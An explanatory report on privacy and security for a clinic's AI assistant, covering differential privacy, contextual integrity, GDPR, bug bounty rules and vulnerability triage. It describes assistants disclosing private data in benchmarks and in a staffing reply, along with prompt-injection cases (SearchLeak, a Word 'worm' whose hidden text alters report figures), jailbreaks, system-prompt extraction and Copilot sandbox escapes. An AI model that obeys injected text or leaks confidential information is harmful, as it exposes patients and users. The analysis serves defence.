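Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one record can affect the result of training. Let *M* be the training procedure, which includes some randomness. Let *D* and *D′* be two data sets that differ by one record, and let *S* be any set of possible outcomes. The procedure is differentially private, with parameters ε (epsilon) and δ (delta), if for every such *D*, *D′* and *S*:

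> Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + δ

A smaller ε gives stronger protection. At ε = 1 and δ = 0, the multiplier is e, or about 2.718. If an outcome has a 1% probability without Ines's record, its probability with the record is at most about 2.7%. The inequality also holds with the data sets swapped, so adding her record can't reduce the probability below about 0.37%.

The "outcome" can include whatever an attacker concludes from the model. Suppose ε = 1 and an attacker's method has a 1% chance of indicating that Ines was in the training data when she wasn't. When she was, the method has at most a 2.7% chance of indicating it. An attacker who starts with even odds can never become more than about 73% sure that she was in the data, since e / (1 + e) ≈ 0.73. At ε = 8 the multiplier is nearly 3,000, and the formula no longer rules out near certainty, although real attacks usually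 do much worse than the formula allows.

The δ term allows for rare failures, and it should be far smaller than one divided by the number of records. If the clinic has 10,000 records and publishes one at random, each record has a 1 in 10,000 chance of exposure. That procedure satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0.0001, even though it always exposes somebody.

Developers usually achieve differential privacy by changing how they train the model. The training software calculates how each record would adjust the model and shrinks any adjustment above a fixed size, so that one unusual record can't have a large effect. It then sums the adjustments and adds random noise, which hides much of the effect that remains.

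*Planting and Mitigating Memorized Content in Predictive-Text Language Models* (2022) compared differential privacy with simpler methods that carry no guarantee. All but one of the simpler methods were largely ineffective, possibly because they assumed too much about what sensitive text looks like. A filter that removes phone numbers, for example, won't catch "the only vet in the village is just out of rehab". Differential privacy reliably prevented memorization in the experiments, but took more computing power and made the models perform worse.

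The guarantee has two gaps that matter to the clinic. Like other defences against memorization, it doesn't protect a letter that the application retrieves. It also doesn't hide facts about groups. If a model learns that doctors prescribe a certain tablet almost entirely for one condition, anyone who knows Ines takes the tablet can use the model to guess her condition, whether or not her record was in the data.

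### Why the protected unit must be stated

The definition compares data sets that differ by one record, so the guarantee depends on what counts as a record. Suppose a supplier tells the clinic that its model has differential privacy with ε = 1 and δ = 0, and the record turns out to be a single message. For a patient who wrote *k* messages, the multiplier becomes e^*k*ε. With three messages, a 1% outcome can rise to about 20%. With five, it can rise to over 99%, so the guarantee gives almost no protection to anyone who chats regularly.

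Making the person the unit solves this, because the limit then covers everything in one patient's account. But in *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022), Brown and colleagues argue that language data doesn't divide neatly by person, because people write about each other. Ines's diagnosis may appear in her own messages, in her cardiologist's letters and in a question from her daughter. A guarantee for each account limits the effect of Ines's messages, but the model can still learn her diagnosis from the letters or her daughter's question.

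The second difficulty they raise is that the text alone often doesn't show what is secret or who is allowed to know it. Ines may have told her whole family about the diagnosis but not her employer. Software that removes private passages before training would need this information.

A company may also need protection as a unit. Suppose a supplier trains one model on records from 50 clinics, with a privacy guarantee for each patient. One clinic's prices appear in thousands of its patients' records, so removing any one patient would barely change what the model learns about the prices. A competitor could then extract the clinic's price list even though the guarantee holds for every patient.

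Brown and colleagues conclude that developers should train language models on text that people explicitly produced for public use. This rule would exclude many useful systems, including models trained on medical letters, and a hospital with careful controls might reasonably disagree with it. It is fairly good advice for a small clinic, which can usually keep its letters in a database and let the assistant retrieve them. This avoids memorization and makes deletion much easier, but the clinic then depends on its access rules to keep the letters private.

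### How much attention memorization deserves

Mireshghallah and Li argue that researchers have given memorization too much attention compared with other ways people lose privacy. They collected 1,322 papers on AI privacy from eight leading conferences between 2016 and 2025 and sorted them by the kind of incident each could help with.

| How information gets out | Share of papers | Examples of topics counted |
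|---|---|---|
| The model reveals training data | 48.4% | Extraction, membership inference, differential privacy, model theft |
| The provider leaks or reuses whole chats | 43.6% | Running models on the user's device, computing on encrypted data |
| A model infers facts about someone | 5.8% | Working out where a person took a photo |
| An agent or search tool passes on chats or documents | 2.0% | Contextual integrity, prompt injection |
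| A model collects scattered public facts | 0.2% | Extracting personal information from public data |

The imbalance is large, but the figures have limits. GPT-4.1 sorted the papers and agreed with a human on 96% of a sample of 50. The categories are broad, so the 92% of papers in the top two rows are not all about memorization. The count also starts in 2016, years before anyone used language-model agents, and it may exclude papers that treat prompt injection purely as a security problem, since these may not have qualified as privacy research.

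The share of papers in the bottom three rows also varied by field. It was 4.4% at machine learning conferences, 13.4% at security conferences and 20% at language processing conferences.

Mireshghallah and Li support their ranking with incidents, which show that the neglected harms are real. Neither the incidents nor the count of papers shows how common each kind of harm is. Their argument is still persuasive for applications like the clinic's. The 2.0% is about 26 papers in ten years, while an assistant that reads files and sends messages can leak information this way every day without anyone training a model.

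### Contextual integrity

Dana's case fits the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity. Social settings such as hospitals, friendships and workplaces each have norms about who shares what information with whom. A flow of information respects privacy if it follows the norms of its setting. Secrecy isn't the aim, since patients usually want their cardiologists to see their test results.

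Describing a flow takes five parameters. When Dana handed in her letter, they were:

- **Sender:** Dana.
- **Subject:** the person the information is about, who is also Dana.
- **Recipient:** the clinic's managers.
- **Type of information:** her diagnosis and treatment.
- **Transmission principle:** the condition under which the information moves, in this case confidentially and for decisions about sick pay.

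The assistant's reply has the same subject, recipient and type of information, but the sender is now the assistant and the condition about sick pay is gone. Checking an access rule couldn't reveal the change because the rule recorded only that managers may open the file. If Dana had asked the assistant to explain her absence to her manager, the same sentence would have been appropriate.

The theory also helps analyze the Character.AI sale. The subject and the type of information stay the same, but the recipient changes, and a contract with no privacy rules for the buyer replaces the old policy against selling personal information. The company's best reply is that the setting stays the same, because users will keep chatting with the same characters. That would be a good answer if the buyer were required to keep the setting the same. The company's announcement describes the buyer as committed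 to high privacy standards, but the November contract did not require it to meet them.

Norms are harder to establish than permissions. Colleagues may discuss their illnesses freely in one workplace and never in another. New products may have no settled norms, and users could reasonably treat a chatbot that poses as a therapist as a confidant, a diary or a game. Nissenbaum starts from the norms of the closest existing setting, then considers whether a new flow of information serves that setting's purposes and the interests of the people in it. The clinic can use this approach to discuss a hard case, but sensible people could still reach different answers.

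Researchers have tested whether models follow such norms. In 2023 the ConfAIde benchmark, which Mireshghallah and Li cite, found that GPT-4 inappropriately revealed private information 39% of the time and ChatGPT 57%, though those models are long out of date. *PrivacyLens* (2024) tested agents and found that models could often answer correctly when asked whether a disclosure was acceptable, but then made a similar disclosure while carrying out a task. Even with instructions to protect privacy, GPT-4 leaked sensitive information in about 26% of cases and Llama 3 70B in about 39%.

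*CIMemories* (2025) tested whether models with stored memories of a user reveal them inappropriately. Each invented user had over 100 attributes, which were appropriate to mention in some tasks but not in others. GPT-5 had inappropriately revealed 0.1% of the attributes after one task and 9.6% after 40. The share reached 25.1% when the researchers ran the same prompts five times, because the model revealed different attributes on different runs. Newer models may well do better, but this build-up is a good reason to test the clinic's assistant over months of simulated use as well as on single replies.

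Asking users to approve each disclosure does not reliably protect privacy. Mireshghallah and Li cite several studies in which human oversight of agents largely failed to prevent privacy harms. The clinic will get better results by blocking the assistant's access to health letters when someone asks about staffing.

### Duties under data protection law

Lawyers usually mean a set of legal duties. The best-known version is the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which applies to personal data, meaning any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Four of its duties bear directly on how the clinic builds an assistant:

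- **Purpose limitation.** The clinic must collect personal data for stated purposes and not use it in ways incompatible with them. It collected Dana's letter to decide on sick pay.
- **Data minimisation.** It must limit the data to what the purpose requires. "Dana has approved leave on Thursdays" would have answered the manager's question.
- **Access.** People can ask what data an organisation holds about them and get a copy. The clinic would need to search its prompts, logs and saved memories as well as the patient database. If the model once generated a note such as "seems anxious about money", that is probably part of the answer.
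- **Erasure.** People can often have their data deleted, although there are exceptions, such as when the law requires a clinic to keep medical records.

An organisation can fail in all of these duties without being hacked. Providers' promises about retention and training help the clinic comply, but they don't determine what the clinic may do with Dana's letter. The GDPR also gives health data extra protection, so the clinic needs a specific legal justification to use the letter at all.

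Data is difficult to erase once a model has been trained on it. The clinic can delete Ines's row from a database in seconds, but a fine-tuned model has no separate record of her to delete. The clinic could retrain the model without her letters, which is expensive, or try to remove their influence from the existing model. *Sleeping Secrets* warns that a model that no longer produces a fact on request may still contain it.

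### When a model is anonymous

The GDPR applies to the model itself only if the model is not anonymous. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, concluded in Opinion 28/2024 (December 2024) that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. It told authorities to decide case by case.

A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in the training data directly from the model, or obtain such data through queries, deliberately or by accident. The assessment has to consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. A model built to provide information about people in its training data would not count as anonymous.

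The EDPB did not set a numerical threshold, so no value of ε automatically makes a model anonymous. Differential privacy can count as evidence of anonymity, along with careful data selection, documentation and tests against attacks such as membership inference. The opinion therefore connects the legal meaning of privacy to the one that machine learning researchers use. But even an anonymous model doesn't exempt the clinic from the GDPR, because the clinic's prompts will still contain patients' data.

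The definition of personal data has been in dispute. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of changes called the Digital Omnibus. According to White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, data would not necessarily have counted as personal under the proposal just because someone could use it to identify an individual. Some data could therefore have lost the law's protection when the organisation holding it could not identify anyone.

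The EDPB and the EU's data protection supervisor opposed the change. In a joint opinion quoted by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, they said the definition "should say what personal data is, instead of what it is not". The member states dropped the amendment from their drafts, and when they agreed their negotiating position in October 2026, they kept the existing definition and added a provision on pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes).

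That provision could still matter. Tar (2026), in *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise*, reports that a September draft treated pseudonymised data as not personal for an organisation that cannot identify the individual. Suppose the clinic sends a provider messages from "patient 4471" but does not share the list linking numbers to names. Under that wording, the messages would remain personal data for the clinic but might not be for the provider. This is hard to rely on with free text, because a patient may reveal her identity in a message, for example by mentioning that she is the town's mayor.

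None of this was law by early December 2026. White reports that negotiations between the EU institutions could not begin until the European Parliament had settled its position. For now, the clinic should use the existing definition.

### One disclosure, four verdicts

The table applies each meaning to the assistant's reply about Dana.

| Meaning of privacy | Did the reply breach it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
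| Control of access | No | The manager's account may open the file |
| Limits on training leakage | No | Nobody trained a model on the letter, and the application retrieved it from a file |
| Contextual integrity | Almost certainly | Dana disclosed her diagnosis for sick pay, and the assistant used it to explain the rota |
| Data protection law | Probably | The purpose had changed, and the reply gave more than the manager needed |

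The legal verdict is less certain because it depends on where the clinic is, what it told Dana when it collected the letter, and whether the manager had a real need to know. The verdict on contextual integrity depends on the workplace, though it's hard to think of one where it would be appropriate to answer a question about staffing with a colleague's diagnosis.

A supplier could therefore truthfully say that the assistant had passed its privacy tests, if those tests covered only access and memorization, but Dana would still have a good complaint. The assistant would produce the same reply even if the clinic encrypted the letter, trained every model with a very small ε and checked the manager's password twice.

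Contextual integrity and the law can also lead to different conclusions. Suppose Dana leaves the clinic and asks it to erase her health information. The clinic deletes the letter but forgets a saved memory that says "Dana: therapy on Thursdays". If nobody opens the memory, no information has flowed to anyone, so the clinic has broken no norm about information flows. But unless the clinic had a legal reason to keep the memory, it has failed in its duty to erase it.

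## Deciding which findings count as vulnerabilities

Suppose Dana complains to the company that makes the assistant. An employee there triages her report, deciding whether it describes a vulnerability, how serious it is and which team should handle it. If the company defines a vulnerability as a failure of access control, the employee will probably close the report, since the manager's account was allowed to open the letter. If the definition also covers using information for the wrong purpose, an engineer may start work on it that day.

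A serious rating usually gets a flaw fixed sooner. In its severity rules for online services, Microsoft promises to always prioritize issues it rates Important or Critical, the top two of its four levels, but this does not commit it to a deadline. Researchers writing for the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, reported that agents built with Microsoft's Copilot Studio could leak data without the victim clicking anything. Microsoft rated the flaw Critical and fixed it within two months. EchoLeak took five months, partly because Microsoft found further problems in May after attempting a fix in April, according to Fortune.

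The rating also determines what the finder earns. Many companies run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. Under Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, last revised in October 2026, prompt injection belongs to a category called "inference manipulation". A complete report there earns $8,000 if Microsoft rates the flaw Critical, $4,000 if Important, $1,000 if Moderate and nothing if Low. Finders therefore have a reason to argue for a higher rating, and Microsoft, which makes the decision at its "sole discretion", has a reason to resist.

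Customers may not hear about a flaw unless it gets a CVE number, which identifies it in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities. A researcher writing for the company Pistachio found a different Copilot flaw. Microsoft told the researcher that the flaw would not get a CVE number because the fix would reach customers automatically. The researcher replied that this contradicted Microsoft's published policy.

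Microsoft has a policy that people can dispute, but 36% of the 264 companies examined in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) offered no channel for reporting vulnerabilities. Only 18% explicitly mentioned risks related to AI.

### Three sets of rules

In its classification for AI systems, Microsoft rates a prompt injection by what the attacker gains. An injection that lets the attacker take another user's data or use their privileges is Critical if the victim doesn't have to do anything and Important if the victim has to click. Injections that only influence the model's output have a separate entry.

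Microsoft rates attacks that use a model to infer hidden information partly by how confidential that information is. Learning that a confidential record was in the training data is rated Moderate. Reconstructing the record, or working out a missing detail such as a diagnosis, is rated Important. If the data was public, all of these are rated Low. The attacker must also reach a "sufficient level of confidence or accuracy", but Microsoft gives no figure.

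Microsoft assesses harmful or offensive output separately, as a content issue, and does not give it a severity rating. It decides only whether to investigate, based on factors such as how detailed the model's response was and whether the same information is easy to find elsewhere.

Google opened its AI Vulnerability Reward Program in October 2025. It covers flaws in which interaction with a generative model is integral to the problem, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. The company wanted to clear up confusion about its earlier rules. Two of its managers admitted that the scope "wasn't always clear", according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*.

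Google's AI bug bounty program now has eight categories. The highest base reward is $20,000, for an attack that changes a victim's account or data in a flagship product such as Search or Gemini. Stealing sensitive data earns up to $15,000, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Bonuses for novelty and a well-written report can raise the top payment to $30,000.

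SecurityWeek also reports that prompt injections are out of scope. However, Google employees Kotheimer and Di Bartolo presented the programme differently in *Google's AI Vulnerability Reward Program (AI VRP)*, a poster for the DEF CON security conference in August 2026. Their examples of what it covers include data theft and harmful actions caused by indirect prompt injection. Both accounts can be correct if Google excludes injections that change only what the model writes but accepts those that harm a victim's data or account. Google (2023) had already made a similar distinction for inputs that make a model misclassify something. It accepted reports if an attacker could reliably trigger the error in a security control, and rejected them if the wrong answer could not feasibly lead to harm.

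OpenAI runs two public bug bounty programmes. The Security Bug Bounty covers cases where users reach data or functions beyond their permissions. The Safety Bug Bounty, launched on 25 March (OpenAI, 2026), covers issues that pose a meaningful risk of abuse or harm "even if they don't meet the criteria for a security vulnerability". OpenAI's staff can move reports between the two. The safety programme pays up to $7,500, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*.

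This was a change of policy. OpenAI had explained on its page at Bugcrowd, which runs bounties for others, that model safety issues did not fit a bounty because they "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". OpenAI still applies some of that reasoning in the new programme. It may consider flaws outside its listed categories, but only if they lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps".

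The table sorts five findings under the three companies' rules.

| Finding | Microsoft | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| An injected email leaks another user's data | Critical with no click, Important with clicks | In scope as theft of sensitive data | In scope as a safety issue if it works at least half the time |
| A jailbreak affects only the user's own session | Content issue with no severity rating and no bounty | Out of scope; users can report it through the product's feedback feature | Out of scope in public; private campaigns cover some harms |
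| The system prompt is revealed | Not a vulnerability | No category of its own | Not named; may count as proprietary information |
| Someone infers training records | Low to Important | No category of its own; may count as sensitive data | Not named; may qualify case by case |
| Someone steals model weights | Critical if extracted through the model and confidential; ordinary rules if copied from a server | In scope as model theft | Not named; probably proprietary information |

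The companies differ most in how they label the injected email. Microsoft calls it a vulnerability, and OpenAI lists it under safety. Under the clinic's rule for its own incidents, the injected email is a security failure because a stranger reads data the user was promised would stay confidential. OpenAI's label may not change much inside the company, since its two teams share triage. But a finder who looked only at the Security Bug Bounty could miss the right programme for reporting the problem, and customers could overlook it if they counted only "security" reports.

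OpenAI's requirement that the attack work at least 50% of the time is a more serious difference. An attack that works one time in ten would not qualify, even though an attacker can repeat it by sending more emails.

*Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* (Brown and Jaycox, 2024) draws on Google's experience to explain a good practical reason for some threshold. When staff can't reproduce a report, they don't know whether they are doing something wrong, the report is mistaken, or the fault appears about once in a hundred tries. Even a clear video is sometimes not enough, because closely related models respond differently and later training can make a fault disappear and come back. A 50% rule saves the triage team a lot of time, but it is a poor measure of how dangerous an attack is, so it works better for deciding which reports earn a bounty than which flaws to fix.

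Bug bounty rewards are a poor guide to severity. Google pays at most $5,000 for model theft, a third of its maximum for sensitive data, according to Particle.news' *Google Launches Dedicated AI Bug Bounty With Rewards Up to $30,000*. Microsoft rates the extraction of confidential weights Critical, but its Copilot bounty pays $8,000 for a Critical flaw of that type and $30,000 for a Critical code injection. Microsoft's definition of model theft also includes using only the original model's answers to build a copy that works the same way, which doesn't require access to the weights.

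### Why a revealed system prompt may or may not matter

Microsoft states that extracting a service's system prompt "is not considered to be a vulnerability". OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security, includes system prompt leakage in its list of the top ten risks for applications built on language models. These positions are compatible because Microsoft's statement is about what counts as a vulnerability, while OWASP's list is about risks.

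Microsoft is deciding what to do with reports about its own products. Its developers can write each prompt assuming that users will read it. If they write it that way, a report that someone has read the prompt gives them nothing to fix. This assumption is sensible because researchers have extracted a secret code from most of the models they tried.

OWASP advises thousands of developers, some of whom put information in system prompts that doesn't belong there. According to a summary by the IT company TecnetOne, OWASP does not consider exposure of the system prompt a vulnerability in itself. The risk arises when the prompt contains sensitive data, when the application relies on it to enforce a security policy, or when reading it helps someone bypass a control. Attackers can also infer many of the prompt's rules from how the assistant responds to them.

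Suppose the clinic's system prompt includes the password for the calendar and the line "If the user says they work here, show them all appointments." A patient who extracts the prompt can log in to the calendar or claim to be a receptionist. Hiding the prompt better would do little to prevent the false claim, because a patient might think of it without seeing the prompt.

A good rule for the clinic would therefore distinguish between revealing the prompt and what the prompt contains. Revealing it is not a vulnerability, because the clinic already lets patients read it. Having a password, a patient's details or an access rule in the prompt is a vulnerability, even if nobody has extracted it yet. Microsoft's one-sentence rule makes no exception for such contents, so someone who found a working password in a Microsoft prompt would do better to report what the password gives access to.

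OpenAI treats some hidden text as an asset. Its safety programme accepts reports of model output that reveals "proprietary information related to reasoning". OpenAI could therefore reward a report about extracting hidden text while Microsoft rejects a report about the same technique, because OpenAI has decided that it needs to protect this text.

### Whether jailbreaks belong in a bounty

All three companies exclude ordinary jailbreaks from their public bounties. Brown and Jaycox gave the fullest explanation, a year after Google introduced its earlier AI rules. By then, Google had received over 140 reports about its generative AI products and paid more than $50,000 for them. About one in six led a product team to make a change, roughly the same rate as in Google's other bounties.

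One argument is that a jailbreak typically affects only the user's own session, which makes its impact hard to assess. This reasoning works well for rude language but badly for instructions that help someone make a weapon, because the people at risk are not in the session and may never have used the product. This is presumably why Microsoft's content categories include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear information. OpenAI has also run private campaigns on biological risks.

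Duplicate reports are also hard to identify. Google pays the first person to report a bug, but two jailbreaks with completely different wording may exploit the same weakness, and two that look alike may exploit different ones. Without a way to tell, Google could pay repeatedly for one problem.

Brown and Jaycox also pointed out that the number of possible jailbreaks for any model may be infinite, so fully preventing them may be infeasible. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken*, published in August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave answer that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it. These claims can both be true, since a company may be able to block every jailbreak it hears about while infinitely many others remain. Whether fixing the known ones is worthwhile depends on how much extra effort each fix requires of attackers, and neither side gives a figure for this.

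Google conceded that jailbreaks have "real, negative effects" and planned grants for researchers to study them. When it opened the new programme ten months later, it still excluded jailbreaks and asked people to report them through each product's feedback feature. That may be adequate for reporting a chatbot that swears, but someone who has found a reliable way to get dangerous biological instructions needs a reply, and probably some assurance about their legal position. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that researchers currently lack a safe and reliable way to report such findings.

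Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute have suggested a way to separate reporting from payment. According to Professional Security, they developed principles for both bounty programmes and disclosure programmes that cover bypasses of a model's safeguards. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports that they also thought bounties launched by OpenAI and Anthropic could help. A disclosure programme doesn't have to pay anyone, so it avoids most arguments about who was first. The company could then keep its money for narrow bounties on the worst harms, where staff can specify in advance which output counts as a success.

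Google gives good reasons for not paying for every jailbreak, but they do much less to justify offering finders only a feedback button.

### John Russell's four reports

In January 2026 the cybersecurity engineer John Russell published four findings about Copilot that Microsoft had declined to treat as vulnerabilities. The security blog HackingPassion quotes Microsoft as closing the cases because they "do not qualify as security vulnerabilities". TecnetOne describes the findings as follows, with direct and indirect injection apparently counting as two:

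- Russell could make Copilot reveal its system prompt by direct prompt injection.
- He could do the same by indirect injection.
- He could upload a forbidden type of file by encoding it as plain text, then have Copilot reconstruct it inside the session.
- He could run commands in the isolated Linux environment that Copilot uses.

Microsoft replied that none of this crossed a defined security boundary. The effects stayed within the user's own session, and Russell had not gained higher privileges or access to anyone else's data. Russell objected that Anthropic's Claude rejected the same inputs. If one company could block them, he argued, Copilot's behaviour was a validation failure and not an unavoidable limit of language models.

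On the facts TecnetOne gives, Microsoft correctly applied its published rules to the revealed prompt. Under those rules, whether a flaw counts as a vulnerability depends on harm to other users, and Russell's comparison doesn't show that anyone was harmed. The comparison is good evidence that Microsoft could have done better, but a flaw can be real and worth fixing without being a vulnerability under those rules.

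The upload filter is harder to judge because the answer depends on why the filter exists. If Microsoft only wanted to keep Copilot from wasting time on files it can't read, bypassing the filter harms nobody. If an employer relied on it to keep certain files out of Copilot, a user who bypassed it could break a promise made to someone outside the session. The clinic should therefore record the purpose of every filter so that the person triaging a bypass doesn't have to guess.

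Running commands inside a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain whatever runs there, is not necessarily a problem either. The important boundary is the sandbox's edge. Two other findings help to show this:

- The security company Eye Security found a way to run system-level commands in Copilot Enterprise's Python sandbox. Microsoft fixed the flaw but rated it only a medium risk and paid no bounty, according to Windows Report's *Security Flaw in Microsoft Copilot Enterprise Let Attackers Run Code, Now Patched*.
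- Rubrik Zero Labs used a single Word document to break out of Copilot's sandbox into Azure, Microsoft's cloud, as reported by Knight (2026), in *AI sandbox escape uncovered in Microsoft Copilot flaw*.

Russell's commands stayed inside the sandbox and, as far as Microsoft could see, had no more privileges than intended. Eye Security's commands had more privileges than Microsoft intended, and Rubrik's attack escaped the sandbox. All three reports could accurately be titled "Code execution in Copilot", so a triage team that sorted by title would misclassify at least one.

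### SearchLeak

Five months after Russell's disclosure, Microsoft gave its highest rating to another finding that began with prompt injection. Researchers at the security company Varonis had combined three weaknesses in Microsoft 365 Copilot's enterprise search. If an employee clicked one link to a genuine Microsoft address, an attacker could get emails, security codes, calendar entries and files that the employee had permission to read. Varonis named the chain SearchLeak, and Microsoft fixed it.

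SearchLeak differs from Russell's reports in who the principals were. Russell controlled the session and received the output himself. With SearchLeak, the attacker supplied the instructions and received data from files opened under the employee's authority. This is the confused deputy problem again, and it is a breach of confidentiality under almost any definition.

SearchLeak's severity is less clear. Microsoft's classification for AI systems would rate a leak that requires a click as Important, but Microsoft rated SearchLeak Critical. This isn't necessarily a mistake, because the company describes the classification as a guideline and also considers how easy an attack is. On CVSS, a standard severity scale from 0 to 10, Microsoft scored the flaw 6.5 and the US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5, according to The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let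 Attackers Steal Emails* (2026). A score of 6.5 is medium and 7.5 is high. A customer who prioritizes patches by score alone might have put SearchLeak fairly low on the list, although it exposed an employee's whole mailbox.

SearchLeak also shows a weakness in judging findings one at a time. CPO Magazine describes its three parts as "not all that concerning on their own", and two of them were long-familiar kinds of web flaw. If three people had each reported one part, a triage team could reasonably have closed all three reports. Microsoft recognises this problem for one type of flaw. Its Copilot bounty excludes links that redirect users elsewhere unless the finder combines them with another vulnerability to produce something worse.

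This partly supports Russell's side of the argument. His indirect injection revealed only a system prompt, but it also showed that outside text could steer Copilot, which is often the first step in a longer attack. Microsoft didn't need to pay him for that, but the information is still worth keeping because the next finder may supply the missing step. The clinic should keep closed reports searchable and reopen them when a related one arrives.

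### Harm without a leak

The rules are hardest to apply when an attacker changes what somebody reads. *Microsoft Copilot’s ‘Word worm’ still works 144 days after disclosure* (Constantin, 2026) describes a technique that the data scientist Håkon Måløy reported to Microsoft in March and published in July. Hidden text in a Word document can make Copilot alter the figures in a report and can also make it copy the hidden text into the finished file, which then affects the next document someone makes from it. Microsoft had tried two fixes, but neither removed the underlying flaw.

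This attack leaks no data, but it harms the colleague who trusts the altered report, and perhaps the next colleague after that. Microsoft's bounty excludes injections with no security impact on anyone except the attacker, so that exclusion shouldn't apply here. But a triage team that thinks of impact as stolen data could easily classify the finding as "wrong output" and send it to the people who handle hallucinations.

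Hidden text that changes a dose could spread in the same way to the clinic's letter to the next hospital. The clinic would want a quick response even if the first summary happened to be correct.

### Writing a triage rule

The clinic needs to decide in advance how the two developers will sort reports, though it will get fewer than Microsoft and doesn't need a table of rewards. Four questions cover most cases.

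Developers can start by asking whether the finding affects anyone other than the person who reported it. That should include people without accounts, such as a sister whose drinking a patient mentions, and people whom a harmful answer could hurt later. Developers shouldn't require proof that someone has already been hurt, because careful testers use invented data.

Next they ask which boundary the finding crossed. The answer should name one of the clinic's stated promises, such as "a search returns only files that the person asking may open". If no promise matches but the result is plainly unacceptable, the threat model has a gap, and the clinic should add the missing promise and treat the report as valid. Rejecting the report would discourage the people most likely to find the next gap. Asking whether the finder meant harm doesn't help at this stage, for the same reasons that intent is a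 poor first test of security.

How reliably a fault can be reproduced should affect when developers work on it more than whether they count it as a vulnerability. They can record the number of attempts and successes, the model version and the date. If a fault appears in 1% of attempts, developers who try 20 times will miss it about 80% of the time, so when they can't reproduce a finding, they have reason to collect more detail rather than tell the finder they were wrong.

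The last question, which large companies also struggle with, is who is responsible for a report that falls outside security. Microsoft tells people who find vulnerabilities in OpenAI's model to report them to OpenAI, which excludes jailbreaks from its public programmes. Microsoft does accept content reports under the label "AI derived harm", but finders have to know that the label exists. Google distinguishes a vulnerability, which needs a fix, from an abuse risk, which comes with a useful feature and needs limits to stop people exploiting that feature at scale. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* warn that disabling the feature is often the wrong response. For example, someone could use the clinic's appointment reminders to pester a patient, but a daily limit would be better than having no reminders.

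With names filled in, the clinic's rule might sort reports like this:

| Report | Who else is affected | Boundary crossed | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A patient extracts the system prompt | Nobody | None | A developer checks it for passwords and access rules, then closes the report |
| A patient opens another patient's record | The other patient | Permission to read | The security lead, the same day |
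| Hidden text in a letter changes a dose | The patient and later readers | Outside text altered a dose | The security lead, with the pharmacist |
| A manager learns Dana's diagnosis | Dana | The purpose for which she gave the letter | The privacy lead |
| A user obtains instructions for a poison | Possibly a stranger | None, unless the clinic promised that the guardrail would hold | The pharmacist, who also tells the model's provider |
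| Someone sends a patient 200 reminders | The patient | None yet | A developer adds a daily limit |

In a clinic this small, the security lead and the developer who built the assistant may be the same person. It is awkward for them to decide whether a report about their own work is valid, so the finder should be able to ask the clinic's manager for a second opinion. In Dana's case, the manager is the one who read her diagnosis, so the second opinion should come from someone else.

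## Choosing a published threat list and finding its gaps

The clinic wants to find the gaps in its threat model before a patient reports one. Two developers won't think of every failure on their own, so they will probably start from a published list of threats. The good lists draw on far more incidents and research than a clinic will ever see. But definitions of "security" and "privacy" vary between lists, and a team that works through a list heading by heading can easily miss any threat that doesn't have a heading.

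### STRIDE and LINDDUN

STRIDE's six categories suit almost any software. With examples from the clinic, they are:

- **Spoofing:** somebody pretends to be someone else, such as a stranger who emails in a patient's name.
- **Tampering:** somebody changes data without authority, such as the dose in a letter.
- **Repudiation:** somebody can deny an action because there is no reliable record of it. If a receptionist cancels an appointment through the assistant and the log shows only the assistant's account, she can say it wasn't her.
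- **Information disclosure:** somebody learns what they shouldn't, such as another patient's diagnosis.
- **Denial of service:** somebody stops others from using the system, perhaps by flooding it with long requests.
- **Elevation of privilege:** somebody gains powers they shouldn't have, as when a patient gets the assistant to act with a receptionist's permissions.

"Security" here means confidentiality, integrity and availability, plus knowing who people are, what they may do and what they did. For each element of the data flow diagram, an analyst considers the threat categories that apply to that kind of element. Information disclosure, for instance, applies to a data store.

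STRIDE's categories mostly describe what goes wrong rather than the technique used. An instruction planted in the cardiologist's letter could cause tampering, information disclosure or elevation of privilege. STRIDE can therefore cover prompt injection, but its six category names wouldn't lead a developer to think of it.

LINDDUN is a similar list for privacy, also named after the initials of its categories. The table gives slightly shortened definitions from *A LINDDUN-based Privacy Threat Modeling Framework for GenAI* (Liao, Bellemans and colleagues, 2026).

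| Threat type | Meaning | Example from the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Linking | Associating data or actions to learn more about a person or group | The assistant connects an absence on the rota with a health letter |
| Identifying | Learning who someone is | "Patient 4471" mentions that she is the mayor |
| Non-repudiation | Being able to attribute a claim to someone | A log proves that a patient asked about an HIV test |
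| Detecting | Deducing someone's involvement by observation | An outsider works out that a patient's letter was in a training set |
| Data disclosure | Collecting, storing, processing or sharing too much personal data | The manager gets Dana's diagnosis when a note about her leave would have done |
| Unawareness and unintervenability | Failing to inform people or give them a say | A patient doesn't know that the assistant keeps notes on her |
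| Non-compliance | Departing from law, standards or good practice | The clinic keeps a memory that it had a duty to erase |

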